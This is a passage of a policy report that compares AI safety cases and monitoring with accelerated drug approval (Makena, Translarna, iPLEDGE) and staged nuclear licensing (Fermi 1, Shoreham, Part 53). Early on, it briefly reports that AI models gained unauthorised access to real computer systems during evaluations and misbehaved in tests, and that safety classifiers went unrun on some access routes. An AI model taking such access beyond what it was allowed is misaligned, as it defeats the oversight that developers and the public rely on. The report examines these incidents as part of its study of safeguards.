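For the August 2026 report, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The review took 24 minutes, The Next Web reports. The model described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but said it had not had time to address them fully. Publishing them is better than hiding them, but a review that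 comes too late to change a report cannot do what METR's did in 2025. An AI model assessing the risks of its own family of models also has a conflict of interest, which Mythos 5 acknowledged in its review.

### Checks for an auditor

These cases suggest five things that an auditor should require before accepting a safety argument.

- **A cut-off date.** The assessment counts only safeguards that were working on that date, and anything finished later goes into the next one.
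- **A status for each control.** The status should be specific to each place where people or programs can reach the system. "Operating" would have been true of Anthropic's classifiers on some routes and false on the contractor platforms.
- **Evidence of operation as well as design.** A configuration document shows what engineers intended, while logs and live tests show what happened.
- **An owner and a date for each open item.** "Further work" should be an unacceptable entry unless someone has agreed to do it by a deadline, with a stated consequence for missing it.
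- **A conclusion recalculated without the open items.** The result is the current rating, whatever the planned safeguards may achieve later.

The status check works only if the list of routes is complete. An auditor should build that list from records of who has access to the system and then look for the safeguards on each route. An auditor who starts with the safeguards tends to end up checking places where the company already knows they are running.

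To check that the classifiers were running, the auditor could compare the number of exchanges a model handled with the number its classifiers recorded. A shortfall of 133 million would have been hard to overlook. Staff could also send a harmless test message through every route and confirm that it triggers the expected alarm. The equivalent on an aircraft is to inspect the pipes and tanks instead of relying on drawings.

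Other incidents support the need for live tests. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.

The conclusion can be hard to recalculate when nobody has assessed an item. In the Nimrod safety case, removing the unclassified hazards from the total would have made the aircraft look safer. The auditor should instead treat each one as potentially serious until someone assesses it, or report that the overall risk is unknown.

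### The danger of more paperwork

A company could satisfy most of these requirements on paper without making anything safer. It could assign every open item to a manager who has no time for it, or keep postponing the dates. Updating a register also leaves people less time to inspect the system. The Nimrod safety case supports this objection, since it gave hazards a status that made no difference. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, takes the lesson seriously enough that its guidance for inspectors has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps the Review identified.

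Haddon-Cave proposed keeping the documents but making them shorter and more useful. As Risktec describes, he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" and have them follow six principles, abbreviated SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The new name matters because an author has to look for problems to describe the risks, but will tend to look for reassurance if asked to prove that something is safe. Anthropic made a similar choice in 2025, when Bowman and colleagues called their document a risk report because they were describing the existing risk and did not claim to have reached a predetermined level of safety.

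Anthropic does less well by Haddon-Cave's other principles. Its August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and few decision-makers will read it closely. Much of it is evidence that outside researchers need, so cutting it could make the report harder to challenge. A one-page table at the front, listing each safeguard, where it runs and when someone last tested it, would help decision-makers without removing the detail.

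A "home-grown" risk case is compatible with independent review. The people who run a system should write its risk case, because they know how it works and can fix what they find. Outsiders should choose which claims to test and have enough access to test them. An auditor with only a few days would learn more by sending test messages through the contractor platforms than by reading another account of the classifiers' design.

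## Drugs approved before the confirming evidence: the US and European rules

A test message can show within minutes whether a classifier is running, but finding out whether a drug prolongs life can take years, and people with a fatal illness may not have that long. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs on early evidence, provided that they then complete trials to confirm whether the drugs work.

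### From early approval to confirmation

The FDA based this route, known as accelerated approval, on its experience with HIV/AIDS. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, patients were dying and had no treatment available in 1987 when the FDA approved the drug AZT because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood test or the size of a tumour on a scan, that stands in for the outcome patients care about. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) observes that only a small minority of US drugs take this route, but few others attract as much public scrutiny.

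The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* sets out the steps. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition, and the FDA considers how severe and rare the condition is and whether patients have other treatments. The company has to show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", or a medical event that occurs earlier than the outcome of interest. The FDA can then approve the drug, and doctors can prescribe it. The company normally has to run a confirmatory trial, which usually measures how patients feel, how they function or how long they survive. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial confirms the benefit, and may withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

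The FDA applies its usual standard of proof to a drug's effect on the surrogate endpoint. A company must have substantial evidence that its drug shrinks tumours, for example, but it does not have to prove before approval that patients whose tumours shrink live longer. The FDA also accepts more uncertainty about safety, because the early trials are generally smaller or shorter and may miss rare or delayed side effects.

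Patients' lack of alternatives justifies early approval. Someone likely to die within two years gains nothing from a drug that takes four years to reach pharmacies. If the only choice is between an unproven drug and no drug, that person may reasonably accept a lot of uncertainty. The argument is much weaker when a proven treatment is available, because a patient who takes the new drug may give up the proven one. For this reason the FDA generally reserves early approval for drugs that offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.

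The arrangement also depends on removing drugs that fail. When the FDA proposed the rules in 1992, it argued that without a fast way to withdraw a drug, the risk of continued exposure to ineffective or unsafe products would outweigh the potential benefits.

### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. The FDA's case against it, in *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), begins with a trial of 463 women that ran from 1999 to 2002. In that trial, 37 per cent of the women who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those who received a placebo.

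The drug was meant to make babies healthier, but the trial did not show that it did. In 2006 an advisory committee voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for babies' health. Doctors did not understand the causes of early labour well. Some babies may have come early because conditions in the womb were harming them, and prolonging those pregnancies could have made things worse. The FDA changed its position after new research showed that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks do worse than those born at full term, and it approved Makena on February 3, 2011.

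The trial had another weakness. Its designers had expected about 37 per cent of untreated women to give birth early, which was the rate among the women who received the drug, so Makena may have looked effective partly because the placebo group did unusually badly. FDA staff and members of the 2006 committee raised this possibility, and the confirmatory trial was a chance to test it.

The confirmatory trial started in 2009, before approval, and enrolled 1,708 women. Once Makena was on sale, American women became harder to recruit because they could get the drug from a doctor instead of risking a placebo. The company recruited abroad, and Russia and Ukraine together supplied 61 per cent of the participants. The trial ended in 2018.

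| Outcome | First trial: Makena / placebo | Confirmatory trial: Makena / placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% / 55% | 23% / 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% / 31% | 11% / 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% / 20% | 5% / 5% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 11.9% / 17.2% (not statistically significant) | 5.4% / 5.2% |

The larger trial found no benefit to babies and did not reproduce the effect on early birth that had justified the approval. FDA staff later wrote that they would not have approved the drug by any route if they had seen both trials in 2011.

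The company announced the failure in March 2019. In October 2019, an advisory committee voted 16 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed the benefit, and FDA staff proposed withdrawal on October 5, 2020. The company used its right to ask for a hearing, which the FDA held in October 2022. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) records the arguments.

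Covis, which had bought Makena's maker, agreed that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies. It argued that the women in that trial were at lower risk than those in the first, and proposed keeping the drug on sale for women at high risk while it studied them further. It cited an analysis of a subgroup of 87 women. FDA staff replied that Covis had chosen its method after seeing the data, and that they could find no group of women whom the drug had helped in both trials. Covis also warned that withdrawal would leave minority women, who suffer most from early birth, without options. Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician on the committee, replied, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." Covis further warned that patients would turn to versions mixed by compounding pharmacies, which follow looser manufacturing rules.

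The two sides disagreed most sharply about whether Makena should stay on sale during another trial. FDA staff estimated that a new trial would take at least ten years, by which time Makena would have been on sale for at least 20 years without confirmation. They also thought an American trial would be impossible while women could get the drug without enrolling. The committee's patient representative agreed, saying that if the drug were on sale she would find a way to get it. Another member feared instead that withdrawal would make women too suspicious of the drug to volunteer. The committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on sale.

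The FDA withdrew Makena and its eight generic versions on April 6, 2023 (FDA, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the agency had never before formally forced such a drug off the market, because earlier manufacturers had withdrawn theirs once it made its intentions clear. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reported that the agency also refused to let patients finish their courses of treatment first.

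Makena was on sale for 12 years and two months. The result of the confirmatory trial came after eight years, and the FDA took another four to act on it, so the drug spent a third of its time on the market after the evidence had arrived. A woman could receive up to 20 injections in a pregnancy, with risks that included blood clots and depression. Several committee members pointed out that the trials had not proved Makena useless, but that gives patients no reason to accept those risks.

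### The record since 1992

Makena's withdrawal was unusually slow and contested. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), gives the broadest count of how often companies have kept their promises. It covers all 278 applications that the FDA's drug centre granted accelerated approval from 1992 to 2021. As of May 2022, 104 still had incomplete trials. Companies had finished the trials for 139 others, in 48 months on average, and 35 applications had ended in withdrawal, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

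Of the 104 applications with incomplete trials, 35 had at least one trial past its original deadline, and four of those had trials that were between five and almost 12 years late. The late applications were 34 per cent of the incomplete ones and 13 per cent of the total. Both figures probably understate how often trials run late, because they leave out trials that finished after their deadlines. However, a quarter of all the approvals dated from 2020 and 2021, and many of their trials would not have been due yet.

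The public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of that money may have bought effective treatment, but nobody could yet say how much.

A confirmatory trial can finish without showing whether a drug helps patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) used public FDA data to follow 46 uses of cancer drugs granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46, or 43 per cent.

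At least nine uses therefore gained regular approval without showing either benefit. Part of the explanation is that many companies replaced one surrogate endpoint with another. In the wider sample of approvals from 2013 to 2023, the FDA based only 19 of 48 conversions on overall survival. It based 21 on progression-free survival, the time before a cancer grows or spreads, and seven on measures of how many tumours shrank, and it made one despite a negative trial. Delaying the growth of a tumour can matter to patients, but *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between such delays and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate. A promise of later evidence is worth less if the company can satisfy it with evidence much like what it already had.

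Naci and colleagues also counted patients, and estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare received cancer drugs for 90 uses during the period of early access, from 2012 to 2020. About 17 per cent of these patients received a drug for a use that was later withdrawn, and 45 per cent received one that prolongs survival. Early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life, a large benefit that a rule against early approval would have prevented. But three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the gain.

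These estimates apply survival results from trials to Medicare patients, who may be older or sicker than trial participants. When insurance records did not show why a patient had received a drug, Naci and colleagues assumed it was for the use with a proven survival benefit, which tends to make accelerated approval look better. Even so, their results suggest that accelerated approval can do a great deal of good even when most patients treated under it receive a drug that has not been shown to prolong life.

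Favorable results also tend to arrive sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) examined 102 confirmatory trials of cancer drugs approved between 1992 and 2022. The median time to full approval was 2.15 years for drugs whose trials showed a survival benefit and 3.7 years for the rest. Part of the difference may come from the diseases, since survival takes longer to measure in slow-growing cancers. Still, a reviewer who has received no results by the deadline should become less confident that the drug works.

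### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) to deal with late trials and slow withdrawals. The FDA must now set the conditions for a confirmatory trial by the date of approval, and these may include enrolment targets and a completion date. It can also require the trial to be under way before approval. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can withdraw a drug if the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence.

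The law also shortened the withdrawal procedure. The company still receives notice, an explanation, a meeting with the head of the FDA or a delegate, and a chance to appeal in writing. The public can comment. The FDA must consult an advisory committee if the company asks, unless a committee has already advised it on the withdrawal.

"Under way" could mean that a company has signed up one patient or nearly all of them. In March 2024 the FDA rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of the state of enrolment in its confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?* A Regeneron executive complained that the industry needed to know what "well underway" meant. The FDA answered in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), which sets three conditions:

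- the trial has a target completion date that reflects prompt work
- the company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time
- patients have started to enrol

The FDA judges progress by how fast patients are joining and how many hospitals or clinics are taking part. It asks companies to propose benchmarks in advance. If it expects recruitment to become especially difficult once the drug is on sale, it may require full enrolment before approval. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that cannot start yet, such as one that depends on a future outbreak.

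A company with only a plan for a trial therefore has to start it before selling the drug, while it still has a strong commercial reason to move quickly. However, the guidance is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in May 2026, 16 months after publishing it. Under the statute itself, the FDA "may" require a trial to be under way and "may" withdraw a drug that fails, so much depends on the agency's willingness to act.

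The reform could have shortened only part of the delay in withdrawing Makena. The drug's confirmatory trial was already under way in 2011, so the best-known new rule would have changed nothing. A requirement to finish enrolment first might have brought the result forward but delayed the approval. The shorter procedure, which did not apply to Makena because the FDA had already proposed withdrawal, could have saved much of the two and a half years between the proposal and the final decision. But the FDA also took 19 months to propose withdrawal after the company announced the result, and the law sets no deadline for that step.

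It is too early to tell how well the reform works. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6, but their study covers many decisions made before the new law, so FDORA cannot explain the whole drop. Problems with the original approvals may also persist. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) reviewed 24 drugs and found three that the FDA had approved despite objections from its own reviewers or advisory committees. Two have left the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is delayed. HHS OIG asked the FDA to define when its internal council on accelerated approval must give advice. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation was closed unimplemented in May 2026.

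### Europe's one-year authorisations

The European Union has a similar route, called conditional marketing authorisation. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the drug, and the European Commission decides whether to authorise it. The drug must meet an unmet medical need, its benefits must appear to outweigh its risks, and the company must be likely to provide the missing data. The benefit to public health of having the drug immediately must also outweigh the risk of deciding without those data.

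In Europe, the company accepts "specific obligations", usually to complete certain studies by certain dates. The conditional authorisation lasts one year, and to renew it each time the company has to apply and show that the drug should stay on the market. An accelerated approval in the United States, by contrast, continues until the FDA acts to end it. Once the company has provided the missing data, the European Commission can replace the conditional authorisation with a standard one.

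European regulators often have to decide on equally early evidence. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* examined 52 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval in the US and had also been reviewed in Europe and England. When the EMA assessed them, only five had shown longer survival in the trials the FDA had required. Four more had done so by the time NICE, which advises England's health service on which drugs to pay for, assessed them.

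Annual renewal can also become routine. The Commission conditionally authorised Translarna in July 2014 for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. A confirmatory trial missed its main goal, but the authorisation continued on condition that the company run another. That trial did not confirm the benefit either, and in September 2023 the EMA's scientific committee recommended against renewal. The company asked for a re-examination, and the Commission later sent the question back to the committee. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025.

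Translarna had kept its authorisation for ten years and eight months, only 18 months less than Makena. An authorisation stays valid while the Commission considers a renewal, so the one-year limit did not force a quick decision. Families with few other options also had strong reasons to want the drug to remain available. An expiry date requires the company to ask for more time, but the regulator can still grant it.

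### Safety controls that must work when sales begin

Companies could already manufacture Makena and Translarna to the required standard, but there was no proof that the drugs helped. The FDA knows that some other drugs work but are too dangerous to sell without special precautions. It is much stricter about those precautions than about late evidence of benefit.

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme for a particular drug. Some programmes only provide information. Stricter ones allow only trained doctors or certified pharmacies to supply the drug, or require a laboratory test before each prescription. When the FDA makes a REMS a condition of approval, the company may not sell the drug unless it complies with it. If pharmacists need an authorisation code to supply the drug, the system that issues the codes must be working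 before they can do so.

The acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects, is one example. Patients who could become pregnant need a negative pregnancy test before each month's supply, and the pharmacist must get authorisation through a shared computer system called iPLEDGE. In December 2021 the manufacturers moved iPLEDGE to a new platform, and many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not access it. Some patients missed their treatment because the failure stopped the supply of the drug instead of letting it continue without the check. By contrast, the conversations on Anthropic's contractor platforms continued for 11 months while the classifiers were off.

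Requiring a REMS to run from the start does not prove that it works. Companies assess their programmes after sales begin, and injuries can still happen when a pharmacy follows every step. The FDA can also add a REMS to a drug already on sale when it learns of a new danger, and patients remain exposed to that danger while the company sets up the programme. But if the FDA knows before approval that a drug is safe enough only with a control, it requires the control to be in place from the start.

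An AI monitor that is running but untested is therefore most comparable to a confirmatory trial. A monitor that does not exist is more like a REMS that nobody has set up, and accelerated approval offers no precedent for going ahead without the monitor.

### Patients and the users of AI

The comparison with confirmatory trials holds best for how evidence accumulates. Astra's refusal rate on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks resembles a surrogate endpoint because it is quick to measure and plausibly related to the outcome that matters, which is how much harm attackers manage to do. This link still needs testing. An AI developer could reduce the risk of the delays seen in drug trials by starting the test before release. It could also specify in advance what result would count as confirmation, so that it could not later substitute an easier measurement.

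The comparison with drug approval holds less well for the people who bear the risk. The FDA approves a drug for a defined group of patients, who need a prescription and usually stand to benefit. They can weigh the uncertainty with a doctor, although Liu and colleagues think patients need clearer information about drugs that turn out not to help. Somebody harmed by a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with an AI model may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Drugs can raise a milder form of this problem when taken during pregnancy, because the child has no say in the treatment. One study reported more cancer among people whose mothers had taken Makena's active ingredient while pregnant. The study had limitations, but the FDA saw it as a reason to doubt the drug's long-term safety for children.

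Few users of a new AI model are in the position of a patient with no other treatment, because most can keep using the previous model. People with an urgent defensive purpose, such as security teams that need to find flaws before attackers do, probably have the strongest case for early access. A developer could give them supervised access without releasing the model to everyone, much as a doctor prescribes a drug only to patients with the relevant disease.

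Sales of AI are in some ways easier to stop than sales of drugs. When the FDA withdrew its approval of Makena, distributing the drug across state lines became unlawful that day, but the FDA acknowledged that some had already reached suppliers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every customer within hours. But it cannot recall the model's weights if it has published them or a thief has copied them. A regulator can also overrule a drug company, whereas an AI developer often has to decide to stop sales against its own commercial interest, unless the law gives someone else that power.

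Drugs and AI safeguards may differ most in what later evidence can show. A trial of 1,708 women could detect whether Makena prevented early births because early births are common. Neither a trial of similar size nor years of use without an accident could confirm that a safeguard keeps the chance of a catastrophe below one in ten million a year, the objective in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. But developers can measure frequent events, such as successful jailbreaks or false alarms, often within weeks, so they have less excuse than a drug company for leaving those tests until after release.

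## Nuclear reactors permitted before safety and waste questions were settled

US law lets a company start building a new kind of nuclear reactor while it is still researching whether the safety features work, which may take years. A reactor under construction normally contains no nuclear fuel, so the company risks its money but the public faces almost no danger from radiation. By contrast, regulators let reactors run and produce spent fuel because they expected the government to open a permanent disposal site, which it still has not done.

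### Permission to build and permission to operate

For most American reactors, the company obtained a construction permit, built the plant and then applied for an operating licence. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

A federal regulation known as 10 CFR 50.35 covers permits for plants whose design is incomplete. In the text published by FindLaw, paragraph (a) lets the NRC issue a permit if it makes four findings:

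- The applicant has described the proposed design, including the main engineering criteria and the major features that protect the public.
- The applicant will supply the missing technical information in its final safety analysis report, and that information can reasonably wait until then.
- The applicant has described any safety features that still need research and development, and will carry out a programme reasonably designed to resolve the open questions.
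- There is reasonable assurance that these questions will be resolved by the latest planned completion date, and that the company can build and operate the plant at the chosen site without undue risk to the public.

To get a permit, a company must therefore name the unproven feature, describe the research and accept a deadline. A promise of "further work", like the one in the Nimrod's safety case, is not enough. The NRC still has to forecast whether unfinished research will succeed, so it gives the planned safeguard some credit, but only towards permission to build. The permit approves the safety of a part of the design only if the company asks for that approval and the NRC grants it. Under paragraph (c), the NRC cannot issue an operating licence until it has the complete final safety analysis and has found reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public.

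10 CFR 50.57 (eCFR, *Issuance of operating license*) lists the other findings the NRC must make before a plant can operate. The agency must find that the company has substantially completed the plant in line with its permit and is technically qualified, that the plant will operate within the rules, and that the licence will not harm public health or national security. The NRC can license a plant with unfinished items if it sets limits that keep operation safe until the work is done. While a hearing on the full licence continues, it can also allow tests at up to 1 per cent of full power, and then further operation below full power.

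In 2026 the NRC added Part 53, an optional set of rules for advanced reactors that took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The text, in eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*, repeats the four findings and adds something close to a performance standard, requiring the company to state what each safety feature must achieve. If the company cannot yet show that a feature does so, it must present a plan of analysis, research or testing that gives "reasonable confidence" that the proof will be ready for the operating licence application.

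Companies can also seek a single combined licence. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) contrasts this one-step route, in Part 52 of the regulations, with the two-step route in Part 50. Under the statute reproduced in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), the NRC needs enough information to support the whole licence before construction, and later checks whether the finished plant passes specified tests. A company that takes this route is less likely to build a plant it cannot use, but is less able to postpone safety research.

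The two-step system works because building a reactor is far less dangerous than running one. AI development has no such clean division, because somebody can steal a model's weights during training, and a model can misbehave in a test, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in 2026. A permit to train a model before its safeguards exist would therefore expose people to risks that a permit to build a reactor does not. The closest AI equivalent to an unfuelled reactor is a data centre where training has not started.

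### Fermi 1: the dispute over the permit

The first contested licensing case decided by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) concerned a reactor later named Fermi 1. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the history in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 miles from Toledo. Breeder reactors produce more nuclear fuel than they consume.

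The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported in June 1956 that it did not have enough information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. A small experimental fast reactor in Idaho had partly melted in November 1955. The Supreme Court later described the committee's report as "at best noncommittal" about safety. The AEC issued the permit anyway on August 4, 1956, without a public hearing, which the law did not then require.

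Three labour unions objected that the reactor would endanger their members' health, safety and property, according to *Atomic Energy Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review. After long hearings, the AEC confirmed the permit in May 1959. It admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material, but it found reasonable assurance that research would settle the question before the reactor started. In June 1960 an appeals court set the permit aside, holding that the AEC had to be as sure about safety before construction as before operation.

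The Supreme Court reversed that decision on June 12, 1961. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure and that the AEC could leave its definitive safety finding until the operating stage. He thought waiting made practical sense because reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve a problem during construction. The regulation then was looser than today's. It required reasonable assurance about a reactor of the "general type" proposed and assurance that the company would supply the missing information, but it did not mention a research programme.

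The unions feared that the AEC would be unable to ignore the company's enormous investment when it decided whether the reactor was safe. Brennan answered that the law forbade the AEC to consider the investment, and that the company was building at its own risk. Before operating the reactor, the company would need a public report from the ACRS, a hearing if the unions wanted one, and a full safety finding. Even then it could raise the reactor's power only in steps, with a public hearing at each. Brennan added that the Court could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers.

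Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He wrote that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", because officials would want to save the investment and no agency wants to be responsible for a costly, useless plant. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in 1954, when Congress was debating the law. Industry witnesses had the opposite complaint, that a company could build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. They asked Congress to change the bill, and Congress declined.

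The majority interpreted the procedure better than Douglas did, but it did not really answer his point about behaviour. A court may have to presume that officials will follow the law, but someone estimating a risk does not, and should ask how often regulators have refused permission after the money was spent.

### The accident in 1966

The AEC licensed Fermi 1, which first sustained a chain reaction in August 1963. On October 5, 1966, while operators were raising its power, a loose zirconium plate blocked coolant flow to part of the core. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. There was no abnormal release of radioactive material outside the plant. Fermi 1 did not run again until July 1970, and in November 1972 its owner decided to close it permanently.

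The plate that caused the meltdown was part of a zirconium lining, which engineers had installed at the bottom of the reactor vessel to protect it if melted fuel ever fell there. By most accounts they added the lining late, in response to reviewers' concern about a meltdown.

The accident mainly shows the danger of adding a safeguard without checking its effect on everything around it. Part 53 now requires a company to demonstrate that each safety feature works "considering interdependent effects", using analysis, tests, a prototype or operating experience. The accident does less to prove Douglas right. Nothing about the loose plate shows that the AEC approved the reactor because of the money already spent, and a sceptical reviewer might well have welcomed the extra protection.

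Raising the reactor's power gradually, as Brennan described, probably did more good than the earlier paperwork. When the fuel melted, the reactor was running well below full power and the operators had time to react. Staged release of an AI model rests on the same reasoning.

### Shoreham and the emergency plan

The Long Island Lighting Company received its construction permit for the Shoreham plant, on the north shore of Long Island, in April 1973. Six years later, the accident at Three Mile Island showed how poorly prepared the area around a plant could be for a nuclear emergency. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made adequate emergency planning outside the plant a condition of full-power operation in 1980, the company was already far into construction.

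In February 1983 Suffolk County concluded that no plan could protect the people living near the Shoreham nuclear plant. Long Island is narrow, and many residents east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to leave. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, backed the county, and both governments refused to take part in an evacuation plan. LILCO, the plant's owner, wrote its own plan, in which its employees would do much of the work.

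The NRC allowed Shoreham to run at up to 5 per cent power in July 1985. In November 1987 it changed its rules so that it could approve a utility's own emergency plan when local governments would not cooperate, on the assumption that officials would do their best in a real emergency. It issued a full-power licence in April 1989. By then LILCO had agreed to give up the plant in a settlement with the state that offered the company financial relief. The plant never entered commercial service, and the state's Long Island Power Authority took it over for one dollar and dismantled it.

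Shoreham is a weaker answer to Douglas than it first appears, even though the plant stayed closed after LILCO had spent about $5.5 billion on it. The NRC still required a plan, but it changed what it would accept as one, and the finished plant then passed. Shoreham stayed closed because two other governments opposed it. New York also had strong financial leverage, because state regulators decided how much of the cost LILCO could recover from its customers.

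Those who favoured opening the plant had a reasonable case for the rule change. If any county could block a licence by refusing to plan for an emergency, local politicians could veto a federal decision without making residents any safer. Police and firefighters probably would have responded to an accident anyway. The objection is that the NRC changed the test after one plant had failed it. An outsider cannot easily tell whether such a change corrects a bad rule or rescues an investment, and it may do both.

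Under Part 53, as under earlier NRC rules, an applicant is supposed to get state and local authorities to certify that the emergency plan is practicable and that they will carry it out. If it cannot get these certificates after "sustained, good faith efforts", it may rely on a utility plan that gives reasonable assurance of protection.

Stopping so late was very expensive. LILCO had expected the plant to cost less than $100 million. Its customers paid much of the final bill through higher electricity prices but received no commercial power from the roughly 800-megawatt plant. The low-power tests had made the reactor radioactive, so dismantling it added nearly $200 million to the bill. Long Island continued to rely on other power stations, many of which burned oil or gas.

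Most of this wasted spending was avoidable in principle. Regulators could have found out before construction whether people could evacuate eastern Long Island by road, but the question came late because the NRC had not required an answer in 1973. When a safeguard depends on other people's cooperation, or on a fact that someone can check cheaply, a regulator should settle the matter before the expensive work begins. Requiring approval at the end is more defensible when the safeguard depends on research that needs the finished system.

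An AI developer faces a smaller version of the same pressure when it has trained an expensive model and finds that the safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI was in that position when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could use what it had learned to train another model, whereas LILCO had one reactor that it could not move.

### Faster licensing in 2026

The NRC has issued construction permits for several advanced reactors. Kairos Power received one in December 2023 for Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt. Kairos intends to learn from Hermes before building larger plants. In early 2026 the NRC issued a permit to TerraPower for a commercial fast reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, which, like Fermi 1, will be cooled by liquid sodium. Each company needs a separate operating licence before it can run its reactor.

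A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 lets applicants make more use of analyses and test results from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). This should strengthen the first safety review, because results from a working reactor are better evidence than a research plan if the commercial reactor is similar enough.

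Other proposals would let companies spend more before the NRC has made any safety finding. On July 1 the NRC (2026) proposed to allow some early work under a general licence once it has accepted an application for review. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency would also narrow its definition of construction, so that developers without a permit could begin work that has no safety significance. Developers could submit less detail in a permit application as long as the NRC could still make the findings in 10 CFR 50.35. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the commissioners would have a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

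The NRC's distinction between important and unimportant construction makes sense for physical safety, because a badly built office block will not damage the core. But it does little about Douglas's concern, because a company that has spent $500 million on turbines and buildings has as much reason to press for a licence as one that has spent it on the reactor vessel. Power Magazine reports that under a separate proposal for nuclear materials facilities, building before approval would in many cases no longer be a reason for refusal if the applicant proceeded at its own risk. Brennan relied on the same idea of building at one's own risk in 1961. The company then knows that it will bear any loss, but there is no assurance that officials will be willing to impose one by refusing a licence.

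The NRC used to hold contested hearings only after its staff had finished their technical review. A rule finalised in October 2026 requires hearings to start as soon as practicable after the agency accepts an objection for hearing, with most finishing in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). If a problem is serious enough to stop the project, an earlier hearing could reveal it before the company spends more money. But opponents may have to make their case without the completed staff analysis, which could make some problems harder to find.

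In November the NRC issued a rule narrowing the job of the ACRS, the committee that doubted Fermi 1, to safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless significant objections force the NRC to withdraw it. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, in support. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investor newsletter, welcomes the change because he thinks the committee had become a second regulator that repeated the staff's work.

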